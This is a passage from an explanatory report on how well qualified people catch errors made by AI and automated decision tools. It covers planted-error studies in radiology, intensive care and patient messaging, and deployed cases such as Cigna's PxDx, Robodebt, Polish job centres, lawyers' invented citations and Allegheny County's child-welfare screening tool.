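For the errors in the lower half of the table, what the deployer chooses to show or keep matters more than the operator's qualifications. A hospital can easily put the patient's words beside the suggested code, or the English beside the Spanish. It can also make checking impossible. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Nabla, which sold a medical transcription tool based on Whisper, erased the original audio for data safety reasons. Protecting patients' privacy is a serious reason to delete recordings, but a doctor who doubted a sentence in the transcript could no longer check it against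 what the patient had said.

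## Experiments that test whether qualified people notice planted AI errors

A doctor who has the recording may still sign a transcript without playing it back. Planted-error studies test whether qualified people catch AI errors when they have the image, the patient's message or the chart in front of them.

### Radiologists and wrong BI-RADS categories

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who each assigned a BI-RADS category to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

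| Radiologists | Number | Right category after a correct suggestion | Right category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average but failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well. A hospital with a good tool could therefore see almost no difference in overall accuracy between its novices and its experts.

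Dratsch's experiment counted an answer as right only if it matched the correct category exactly, although categories 4 and 5 both lead to a biopsy. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with radiology residents, uses a score that treats 1 and 2 as equivalent, and 4 and 5 as equivalent. Dratsch's radiologists might have done better on a score like that.

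Nobody in Dratsch's experiment read the mammograms without suggestions. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions happened to be harder than the other 28, the radiologists would have misread some of them anyway.

### The same readers with and without AI

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists used chest X-rays to decide whether each of 90 patients needed a CT scan to follow up a possible lung lesion. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read the same images four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with results from three supposed AI programs. The researchers had made up these results, including 12 wrong ones that labeled four patients with cancer "Normal" and eight healthy patients "Abnormal". One radiologist suspected the real purpose of the experiment, so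 the analysis covers the other five.

Without AI, the radiologists missed the four mislabelled cancers 2.7 percent of the time. When the software showed the wrong label, the same radiologists missed them between 20.7 and 33.0 percent of the time, depending on how it presented its results.

In the eight false-alarm cases, all healthy patients, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary scan 80.5 to 86.0 percent of the time with AI and 51.4 percent of the time without it. The rate with AI alone therefore overstates the software's effect, because the radiologists would have recommended about 60 percent of those scans without AI.

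Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested mammogram readers on real errors made by a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women whom it flagged. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without the software to 39 percent with it.

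Bernstein and colleagues cite an older study in which Alberdi and colleagues tested an earlier generation of mammography software. When the software missed a cancer, 21 percent of readers using it reported one, compared with 46 percent of readers working without it.

However, Taib's readers did better on the false alarms with the software, correctly clearing 39 percent of the healthy women it had flagged, up from 21 percent when they read alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one image that may explain this. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on a normal mammogram when they read it unaided. Only two did so when the software showed them three prompts on the same mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The researchers classed these prompts as a false alarm, but the readers may have found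 such low scores reassuring.

So readers with the software reported fewer suspicious findings whether or not the woman had cancer. That looks at least partly like a change in response bias, meaning that the readers wanted more evidence before recalling a woman. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. On the missed cancers, the readers' eyes settled on the image 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without, a difference that seems too small to explain a drop of 32 percentage points.

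Smaller errors can also mislead radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers moved 30 percent of an AI system's recommendations up or down by one category. When the radiologists saw the recommendation first, they followed the altered ones in 65 of 180 cases (36 percent). Reading the image and answering first protected them very little, since they still gave up a correct answer for the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (34 percent).

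Radiologists in Pesapane's study rejected nearly two thirds of the wrong recommendations, while those in Dratsch's study corrected a much smaller share. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Dratsch counted it as an error when a radiologist rejected a wrong suggestion but gave another wrong answer.

### Doctors checking AI-written text

Many American doctors now answer patients' online messages with the help of AI drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 such drafts and edited them before "sending" them to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

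- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that a patient's symptoms might mean a blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent said the drafts were safe to use.

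Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent each faulty draft without changing it. At least 65 percent missed each error, so at least 20 percent must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of careful review would have wrongly counted those physicians as careful reviewers.

The missed ketoacidosis was an omission, and *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. But at least 13 physicians also missed the misspelt drug name, which was visible in the draft, so omission can't explain all the missed errors.

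Biro's experiment had no group that wrote replies without AI. Some physicians might have missed the blood clot in their own replies too, especially at the end of a long day. It seems unlikely that 15 out of 20 would have attributed the child's symptoms to a stomach bug without the AI's suggestion, but the experiment can't rule it out.

Wrong advice from a chatbot has also misled doctors trained in using AI. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All the physicians had taken a course in using AI, so they were better prepared than most. One group received correct advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was about 85 percent in the first group and 73 percent in the second. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained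 them, scores on those cases fell by about 24 points.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a more encouraging trial. General cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model from Google, and reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented statements) in 6.5 percent of its responses. They often described the hallucinations as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The paper concludes that cardiologists usually identify hallucinations when they oversee the model, and that the two together make fewer errors overall.

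Nobody planted these errors, so they are probably more typical of the model's real mistakes than the ones in Biro's drafts. But the 6.5 percent figure comes from the cardiologists themselves, so it leaves out any hallucinations they didn't notice.

### Intensive-care doctors and unsafe doses

Doctors did much better in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a patient chart and a colleague playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physician chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change the doses. Two of the six recommendations were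 far too high or too low to be safe.

After each case, the physicians said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. They said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations. The study's abstract gives 92 percent, but that figure also counts physicians who only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Asking would protect a patient only if a senior colleague were available, which may not be the case at night.

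The physicians also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations, but not all of these stops were necessarily errors. Nobody knows the ideal doses for a patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices for the same patient varied widely, so a physician who stopped a safe recommendation might have replaced it with an equally safe one.

Physicians could also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured how far each of them moved towards the recommended dose:

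**influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)**

An influence score of 0 means that the physician ignored the recommendation, and 1 means that she adopted it. Suppose she first chose 100 millilitres an hour, the AI recommended 500 and she settled on 200. Her score would be 0.25, even if she told the researchers that she would have stopped the machine. The average score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, but the physicians most influenced by unsafe recommendations tended to ask for a second opinion.

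Eye-tracking worked for half the physicians. Those physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but didn't look back at the chart, monitor or patient any more than usual. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they may simply have seen that the AI's dose was far from their own.

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the "nurse" then tried up to three times to persuade the physician to change the decision. Only two physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted the unsafe recommendation.

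These physicians probably did better than Biro's mainly because the errors were easier to see. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses could have inflated the stopping rate. The physicians were also under no time pressure. The result is good evidence that specialists reject plainly dangerous advice, but much weaker evidence that they would reject a dose that was 30 percent too high.

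### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

An operator who misses individual errors might still learn, over many cases, that a tool is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this online with physicians and a fictitious disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, and in the first experiment 70 percent of treated and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label.

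The 105 physicians in this experiment gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 on average for the first group and 51 for the second, but the correct answer was 50 for both.

The physicians' choices helped to hide the error. Of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, the average physician treated about 27 and saw roughly 19 recover. Of the 30 others, she treated about 17 and saw roughly 14 recover. To discover that the labels meant nothing, she would have had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients, which were the same in both groups, instead of remembering how many patients got better.

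In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The physicians rated it at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

Vinas and colleagues had previously found the same pattern among members of the public. Medical training therefore seems to have given little protection against it, although the two groups took part in different experiments. In the physicians' defence, they knew nothing about the disease and had no information on whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, which is sensible in most hospitals.

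Participants' attitudes towards AI made no measurable difference in the first physician experiment, but they did in the data-labelling experiment with 2,784 people. In both physician experiments, participants saw the result of every decision immediately, which operators rarely do at work. For example, a radiologist who misses a woman's cancer may not find out for years.

### Passport officers and face examiners

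Identity checks allow a rare comparison between people who do a job every day and people with specialist training in it. When someone applies for a passport, face-recognition software can search existing passport photos for similar faces, in case the applicant already has a passport under another name. An officer then compares the applicant's photo with the software's list of candidates. Most are lookalikes, so the officer has to reject nearly every candidate and still recognise the occasional true match.

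In 2015 White and colleagues tested people on lists produced by software that screened passport applications. Untrained participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60 percent of the lists for children. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, beat both groups by 20 percentage points.

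In a related 2014 study, passport officers compared photos with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14 percent of the photos that showed someone else, and officers with long service did no better than recent recruits. An officer who accepts an impostor usually never finds out, so she can work for 20 years without learning from her mistakes.

In 2018, Phillips and colleagues compared more kinds of expert. Participants judged whether each of 20 difficult pairs of photos showed the same person. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the median facial examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68. "Super-recognisers", people who had shown an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, scored 0.83 without the examiners' training. Fingerprint examiners scored 0.76, so expertise in a related forensic field helped a little.

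The participants in Phillips's test saw no AI suggestions. Howard and colleagues (2020) showed volunteers pairs of faces with a label saying that a computer or a person had judged them the same or different. Labels attributed to a computer shifted the volunteers' ratings about as much as labels attributed to a person. The volunteers remained just as able to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match. The experiment used ordinary volunteers, so it doesn't show whether trained examiners would resist the labels.

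### Which qualifications helped, and by how much

Experience made the biggest difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The AI raised false alarms on some of the scans. Without AI, the inexperienced readers as a group rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, and so did the very experienced readers. With AI, the inexperienced group rated them as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, while the very experienced group stayed at 19.

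The table compares the least and most experienced groups in each study, or the nearest equivalent.

| Study | Measure | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong BI-RADS categories corrected | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Pesapane's experiment | Wrong recommendations followed when shown first | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Brain aneurysms | False alarms rated unremarkable | 23.3% | 63.3% |
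| Festor and colleagues | Unsafe doses stopped | 79% | 83% |
| White and colleagues | Accuracy on candidate lists | Students | Passport officers, no better |

The difference in Festor's study was not statistically significant. Junior physicians in the study also made up for their inexperience by asking for a second opinion much more often than senior physicians did (70 percent against 28 percent). A hospital would miss this if it counted only the unsafe doses each physician stopped alone.

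Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against omissions. An expert can recognise a harmless bend in an artery that the software has marked as an aneurysm, but she has no mark to check when the software misses a tumour. Taib's readers were highly experienced and still missed far more of the cancers that the software had missed. Dratsch's experienced radiologists were much less likely than novices to follow a category that was too high. But experience doesn't fully protect people against false alarms. Most of Bernstein's radiologists had at least three years' experience, and they ordered many more unnecessary scans after false alarms.

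Specialist knowledge seems to matter more than general professional status. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI outputs. The fingerprint examiners compare images professionally, yet they scored well below the facial examiners on faces. Vinas's physicians had medical degrees but no knowledge of the invented disease, and they made the same mistakes as the public. These findings favour a rule like California's, which requires competence in the specific clinical issue, over one that accepts any licence in the field.

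Even relevant knowledge does not ensure that people catch an AI's error. Primary care physicians know the signs of a blood clot, but most of those in Biro's study still sent the AI-drafted reply that did not identify them.

A deployer could instead select operators by testing them, as researchers do with super-recognisers. This is appealing because people with the same job title often differ greatly, but a short test can mislead. Suppose each of Biro's 20 physicians had a one-in-three chance of catching each error. A given physician would have a 1 in 81 chance of catching all four, and the chance that at least one of the 20 would do so is about 22 percent. The physician who corrected all four drafts may therefore be unusually careful, or may just have been lucky. A test would need a few dozen planted errors to distinguish between the two.

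### How the designs distort the results

A planted-error study can measure how many wrong outputs an operator misses. Only if it includes a no-AI comparison can it also measure how many of those cases the operator would have got right without the tool. A hospital that already uses a tool mainly needs the first figure, while one deciding whether to buy it needs both.

| Experiment | Wrong outputs | Where the errors came from | Comparison without AI |
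|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 (30%) | Researchers | No |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 12 of 90 (13%) | Researchers | Yes |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 (47%) | A commercial tool | Yes |
| Pesapane's experiment | 30% | An AI tool, altered by researchers | Yes |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 (22%) | AI-drafted replies | No |
| Festor and colleagues | 2 of 6 (33%) | Researchers | First doses only |

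Researchers can easily overstate the harm that AI does if they don't compare the results with those of radiologists working without it, because every error then looks like automation bias. The false alarms in Bernstein's study are the clearest example of this risk. The catch rate is still valid, because a wrong output that reaches a patient does the same damage whether the radiologist deferred to the software or would have made the same mistake alone.

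The AI tools in the table had error rates far higher than most hospitals would tolerate, so the results greatly overstate how many errors would reach patients. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study let through 54.5 percent of the wrong suggestions. At that rate, a tool that is wrong 30 percent of the time would leave about 164 uncorrected errors in 1,000 mammograms, while a tool that is wrong 1 percent of the time would leave about 5.

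Experiments that plant many errors probably understate how often people would miss each error in practice, because people who see a mistake every few minutes have a reason to stay suspicious. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target object missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. If checking AI outputs works the same way, radiologists will catch a smaller share of errors when their tool is wrong once a week than in a laboratory experiment where it is wrong a third of the time.

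When researchers invent the errors, the measured effect depends on which errors they choose. Extreme doses make operators look better than they would be against ordinary mistakes. Errors on easy images can make the software's influence look larger than it would be in practice. Bernstein's radiologists recognised the four cancers almost every time without AI, so their accuracy had a lot of room to drop when the AI was wrong. Real software presumably makes most of its mistakes on harder images, where radiologists working alone would also do worse. Taib's readers, working without the software, still missed 29 percent of the cancers it had missed.

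Participants also use the tool for the first time in the experiment, so they have no chance to learn its weaknesses. After a year, a radiologist might know that her software makes more errors on women with breast implants, and check their scans more carefully. She will also have seen it give thousands of correct answers, which could make her less careful with other patients.

The absence of real patients also has mixed effects. Physicians who know that nobody will be hurt may take less trouble, which would make an experiment overstate how often they miss AI errors, but knowing that researchers are watching would have the opposite effect. To encourage effort, Bernstein's team told the radiologists that it would compare their results. Festor's physicians had as long as they wanted, unlike most physicians on a busy ward. Bernstein's radiologists had no patient history and only a frontal view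 of the chest, so they had less information than they would at work.

Studies that include only correct AI outputs can be misread as evidence that review works. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye read 20 chest X-rays, ten of them from patients with a collapsed lung. The AI was right about every X-ray. Physicians at first missed a collapsed lung in 339 readings, and in 211 of these (62 percent) they ordered a CT scan after seeing the AI's alert. That would benefit patients, but the study can't show how many physicians would have ordered a scan after a false alert, which Cırıl and colleagues state they did not test.

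An AI tool can be useful even if its users catch few of its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. They may well have missed some cancers because the software missed them, as Taib's readers did, but they found more overall. The review also cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

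## How operators check AI outputs at work: time, workload and authority

The intensive-care physicians in Festor's study had as long as they wanted for each patient and could have rejected every dose without a manager objecting. Operators at work often have less time and risk more by overriding the tool. Evidence from deployed tools is harder to interpret than evidence from experiments, but it covers conditions that experiments leave out, such as monthly scorecards or supervisors who dislike overrides.

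### Cigna's doctors and 300,000 refused claims

Many American states require a doctor employed by a health insurer, called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators told the news organisation ProPublica that they expect the medical director to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and apply her own expertise.

The insurer Cigna handles some claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system lists the diagnoses that justify each test. If a clinic bills for a vitamin D test and the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list for that test, the software marks the claim for refusal and a medical director signs the refusal. According to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, including 121,000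 refused by one doctor, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

Cigna's doctors gave claims less scrutiny than even a 1.2-second glance at each one. A former Cigna doctor described signing refusals 50 at a time in about ten seconds, and former employees said that medical directors never saw the patients' records.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay for a test than to refuse it, because an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, roughly the price of many of these tests. PxDx made refusals cheap to process. In 2014 the company estimated that adding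 one nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That is $135 per refusal, so properly reviewing each claim could have used up the whole saving.

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence. The company added that the system covers about 50 low-cost procedures, runs after treatment, and pays the vast majority of claims automatically, and that its refusals make up less than 1 percent of all claims. Whether the software counts as AI matters little here, because it recommended a decision and a qualified person signed it. Cigna's other points matter more. Matching codes is easy for software, and a doctor who opened every file might have agreed with most of the refusals. There is no public figure for how many refusals were wrong.

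At least one of Cigna's denials was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and Cigna refused to pay $350 for the blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary.

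Appeals can correct some errors that the first reviewer misses, but Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, nobody would have examined 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals. ProPublica later reported on a congressional letter that cited an 80 percent reversal rate for some of Cigna's prior authorisation refusals. Prior authorisation, in which patients need approval before treatment, is a separate process, so that rate can't be used as the error rate for PxDx.

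Patients sued, and Cigna argued that it had kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because medical directors used the software. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading and held that a plan promising a medical director's decision does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court also considered an older California provision that, in the same words as SB 1120, reserves such refusals for licensed clinicians. It reasoned that if doctors really spend 1.2 seconds on each request, they cannot even oversee the algorithm.

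The court had to take the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so the order decides only what the law would require if those allegations are true. The court also found that PxDx had not been used to refuse the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and two named plaintiffs remained.

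Prior authorisation reviewers at Cigna faced a milder version of the same pressure. A ProPublica article republished by the doctors' group PNHP describes dashboards from early 2022 with a target of four minutes per case. That is 200 times as long as a PxDx refusal took and long enough to open a file, but a former medical director recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do the cases well in that time.

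### AI drafts of messages to patients

Clinicians who answer patients' messages have more time and more freedom. They can send an AI-written draft, edit it or ignore it, and they remain responsible for what the patient receives.

Clinicians mostly ignore the message drafts that AI offers them. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. When the software offered a draft, clinicians started from it 19.4 percent of the time. They preferred drafts that were short, readable and informative. Physicians tended to prefer neutral text, while support staff were more open to a warmer tone.

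Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, against 355 seconds for replies written from scratch. Clinicians started from the draft for a fifth of the messages, so the 24-second saving averages under five seconds per message. That saving disappears if they spend more than about six seconds looking at each draft they don't use. Clinicians also probably started from the draft when the question was easy, which may explain some of the difference in time.

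Other studies also found that AI drafts did not consistently save time. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, access to drafts was associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and reports that use was low in practice, that clinicians edited nearly every draft they used, and that time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt that the drafts had reduced their workload.

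In the largest study of this kind, Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system, and built a tool that compares AI drafts with what clinicians would write. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, published in July 2026, reports that the drafts were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

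In one exchange, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft reply suggested that she might need to adjust her diet while she got used to the medication. The physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. Every statement in such a draft can be true, so proofreading wouldn't have caught the problem. The physician had to think about the patient's question independently. Most physicians in the experiment with faulty message drafts apparently didn't do this.

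The Dartmouth study *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft* (2026) measured how much text a clinician would have to change in an AI-drafted reply. It left the time this takes to future work, so it doesn't show whether fixing a draft takes longer than writing a reply. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, reports that colleagues save about 25 percent of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a doctor who has to change 75 percent of a draft may lose time, and that drafts will help substantially only when the doctor changes less than 30 percent. The study also found that models drafted better replies when the researchers adapted them to the clinicians' own way of answering, which cut the editing by 26 percent, according to Dartmouth.

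Under time pressure, a doctor who finds an AI draft slow to correct can discard it, which makes the hospital a little less efficient but harms no patient. She can also send it after a quick look. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed health professionals who use generative AI for clinical documents, and 64 percent had come across an error that mattered clinically. Respondents reported checking an average of 70 percent of outputs line by line, and those who trusted the AI more checked less completely. The true share may be lower, given that pilots in Mosier's research "remembered" confirming cues that had never been there.

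### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on details such as age, education and work history. The category determined what help they could get. A client adviser interviewed each person and could change the category if it didn't fit.

AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that advisers had questioned fewer than one in 100 of the algorithm's decisions. The algorithm was probably wrong more often than that, because it used only a short questionnaire to estimate how far a person was from finding work. Advisers, who met people face to face, would often have known more, for example that a woman with an excellent work record was now caring for a sick parent.

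According to the EDPS, advisers left such categories unchanged because they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and because the software presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess against an individual case. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

More training would have helped the advisers who didn't know when to override, but not those whose managers had banned it. On paper, every adviser had the authority that the EU's AI Act will require of overseers. But a manager can remove that authority with a remark in a meeting, so an auditor who read only the rules would have found nothing wrong.

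### Robodebt and its targets

Australia's welfare agency used Robodebt from 2016 to 2019 to find people it had supposedly overpaid. The software compared the income people had reported to the agency with their tax office records, and raised a debt when the two did not match.

The method was flawed because benefits depended on income in each fortnight, while the tax office often had only a yearly total, which the software spread evenly across the year. For example, a student might earn 13,000 Australian dollars between July and December, then lose her job and claim benefits from January. Her average over the Australian tax year, which runs from July to June, would be 500 dollars a fortnight. The software would count 500 dollars as her income in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported none, and calculate a debt she didn't owe.

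Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices. According to the EDPS, investigations found that many employees processed them without proper review, in an agency whose targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy. An employee who stopped to ask for payslips would have sent fewer notices and looked less productive.

Targets explain only part of the failure. An employee who carefully checked the student's case and confirmed that 13,000 divided by 26 is 500 would still have approved the debt. To catch the error, she would have had to question the averaging itself. The same error affected thousands of other cases, which no individual reviewer could correct one notice at a time. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later agreed to refund 721 million dollars on about 470,000 debts.

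The EDPS treats Robodebt as a failure of "fitting intentions", the fourth of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. This seems a little unfair to the staff. Most of them probably meant no harm, and they did what their employer had defined as good work.

### The European Commission's study of 1,400 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested more directly whether operators put their employer's interests first. According to the EDPS, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions in field experiments, some with recommendations from an AI system and others without. The researchers used two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce discrimination.

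The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one. If human oversight worked as a check on unfairness, they should have followed the fair one more often. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not the company had stated those interests explicitly.

The professionals had little or no sensitivity, in the signal-detection sense, to unfair recommendations, so asking them to intervene more often would have changed fair and unfair recommendations alike. One reason may be that unfairness is hard to see in a single application, as with the hiring software that invited three women and four men. But the participants' preference for the company's interests suggests that some would have acted the same way even if they had seen the unfairness. A loan officer whose bank judges her by defaults, for example, has a good reason to refuse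 a risky applicant but no comparable reason to ask whether the risk estimate is biased.

A deployer could tell operators that fairness is part of the job and include it in their appraisals. The study gives some reason to expect this to work, since its participants were evidently quite responsive to what their organisation wanted.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers who cite nonexistent, AI-generated cases can't blame a lack of time, a heavy workload or a lack of authority. A licensed lawyer signs the document, has full authority to change it, and can check whether a case exists by looking it up in a legal database, which takes about a minute and requires no understanding of how the AI works.

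Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 cases and was growing by several a day. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves, so the total overstates the number of lawyers involved.

In September 2025 the California Court of Appeal decided *Noland v. Land of the Free*. A lawyer had written an appeal brief, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He didn't read the final text before filing it. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were invented. He told the court he hadn't known ChatGPT could make up quotations.

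The court fined him $10,000 but did not object to his use of AI. It reasoned that a lawyer's signature has always meant that he has read the authorities he relies on, and that no filing should contain a citation the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". On this view, his ignorance of the technology did not matter, because a lawyer who read the cases he cited would have found the problem without knowing anything about language models.

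The opposing lawyers, who were also qualified readers, missed the invented quotations too. They did not alert the court, which refused to make him pay their legal fees partly for that reason. They had a strong incentive to find flaws in the brief, so the case suggests that an adversary is not a dependable check either. The judges and their staff caught the error because they looked up the cases.

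Charlotin's database can't show how often lawyers check AI outputs, because a lawyer who finds an invented case in her draft deletes it and no court hears of it. The 500 cases include only failures that somebody eventually noticed. They do show that licensed lawyers sometimes skip the check even when it is easy.

### Child-welfare screeners who corrected a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence from a deployed tool comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a call worker decides whether to screen the report in, which sends a social worker to the family, or screen it out.

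In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It estimates how likely each child is to be taken into care and how likely someone is to report the child again. The estimates are based on public records on everyone connected with the report, including past child-welfare cases, criminal history and use of behavioural health services. The worker sees one number from 1 to 20, the highest score for any child on either measure. If a child scores 18 or more for being taken into care, the tool displays the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

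The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so a family with a long record could appear to have none. Most displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones, but some were far off. After the county disclosed the fault, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used it as a natural experiment, recalculating the scores and comparing them with the workers' decisions. The data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding cases in which the worker had no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse.

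The workers screened in about 45 percent of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but they chose different reports afterward, so they had not simply ignored it. Among reports whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent.

They also resisted it when it was wrong:

- They screened in 66 percent of all the reports that displayed the mandatory label, and 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake. The first figure includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct labels must have been above 66 percent.
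- Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the rest.
- When a report deserved the mandatory label, they screened it in at about the same rate whatever the screen displayed, even if the displayed score for being taken into care was more than 12 points too low.

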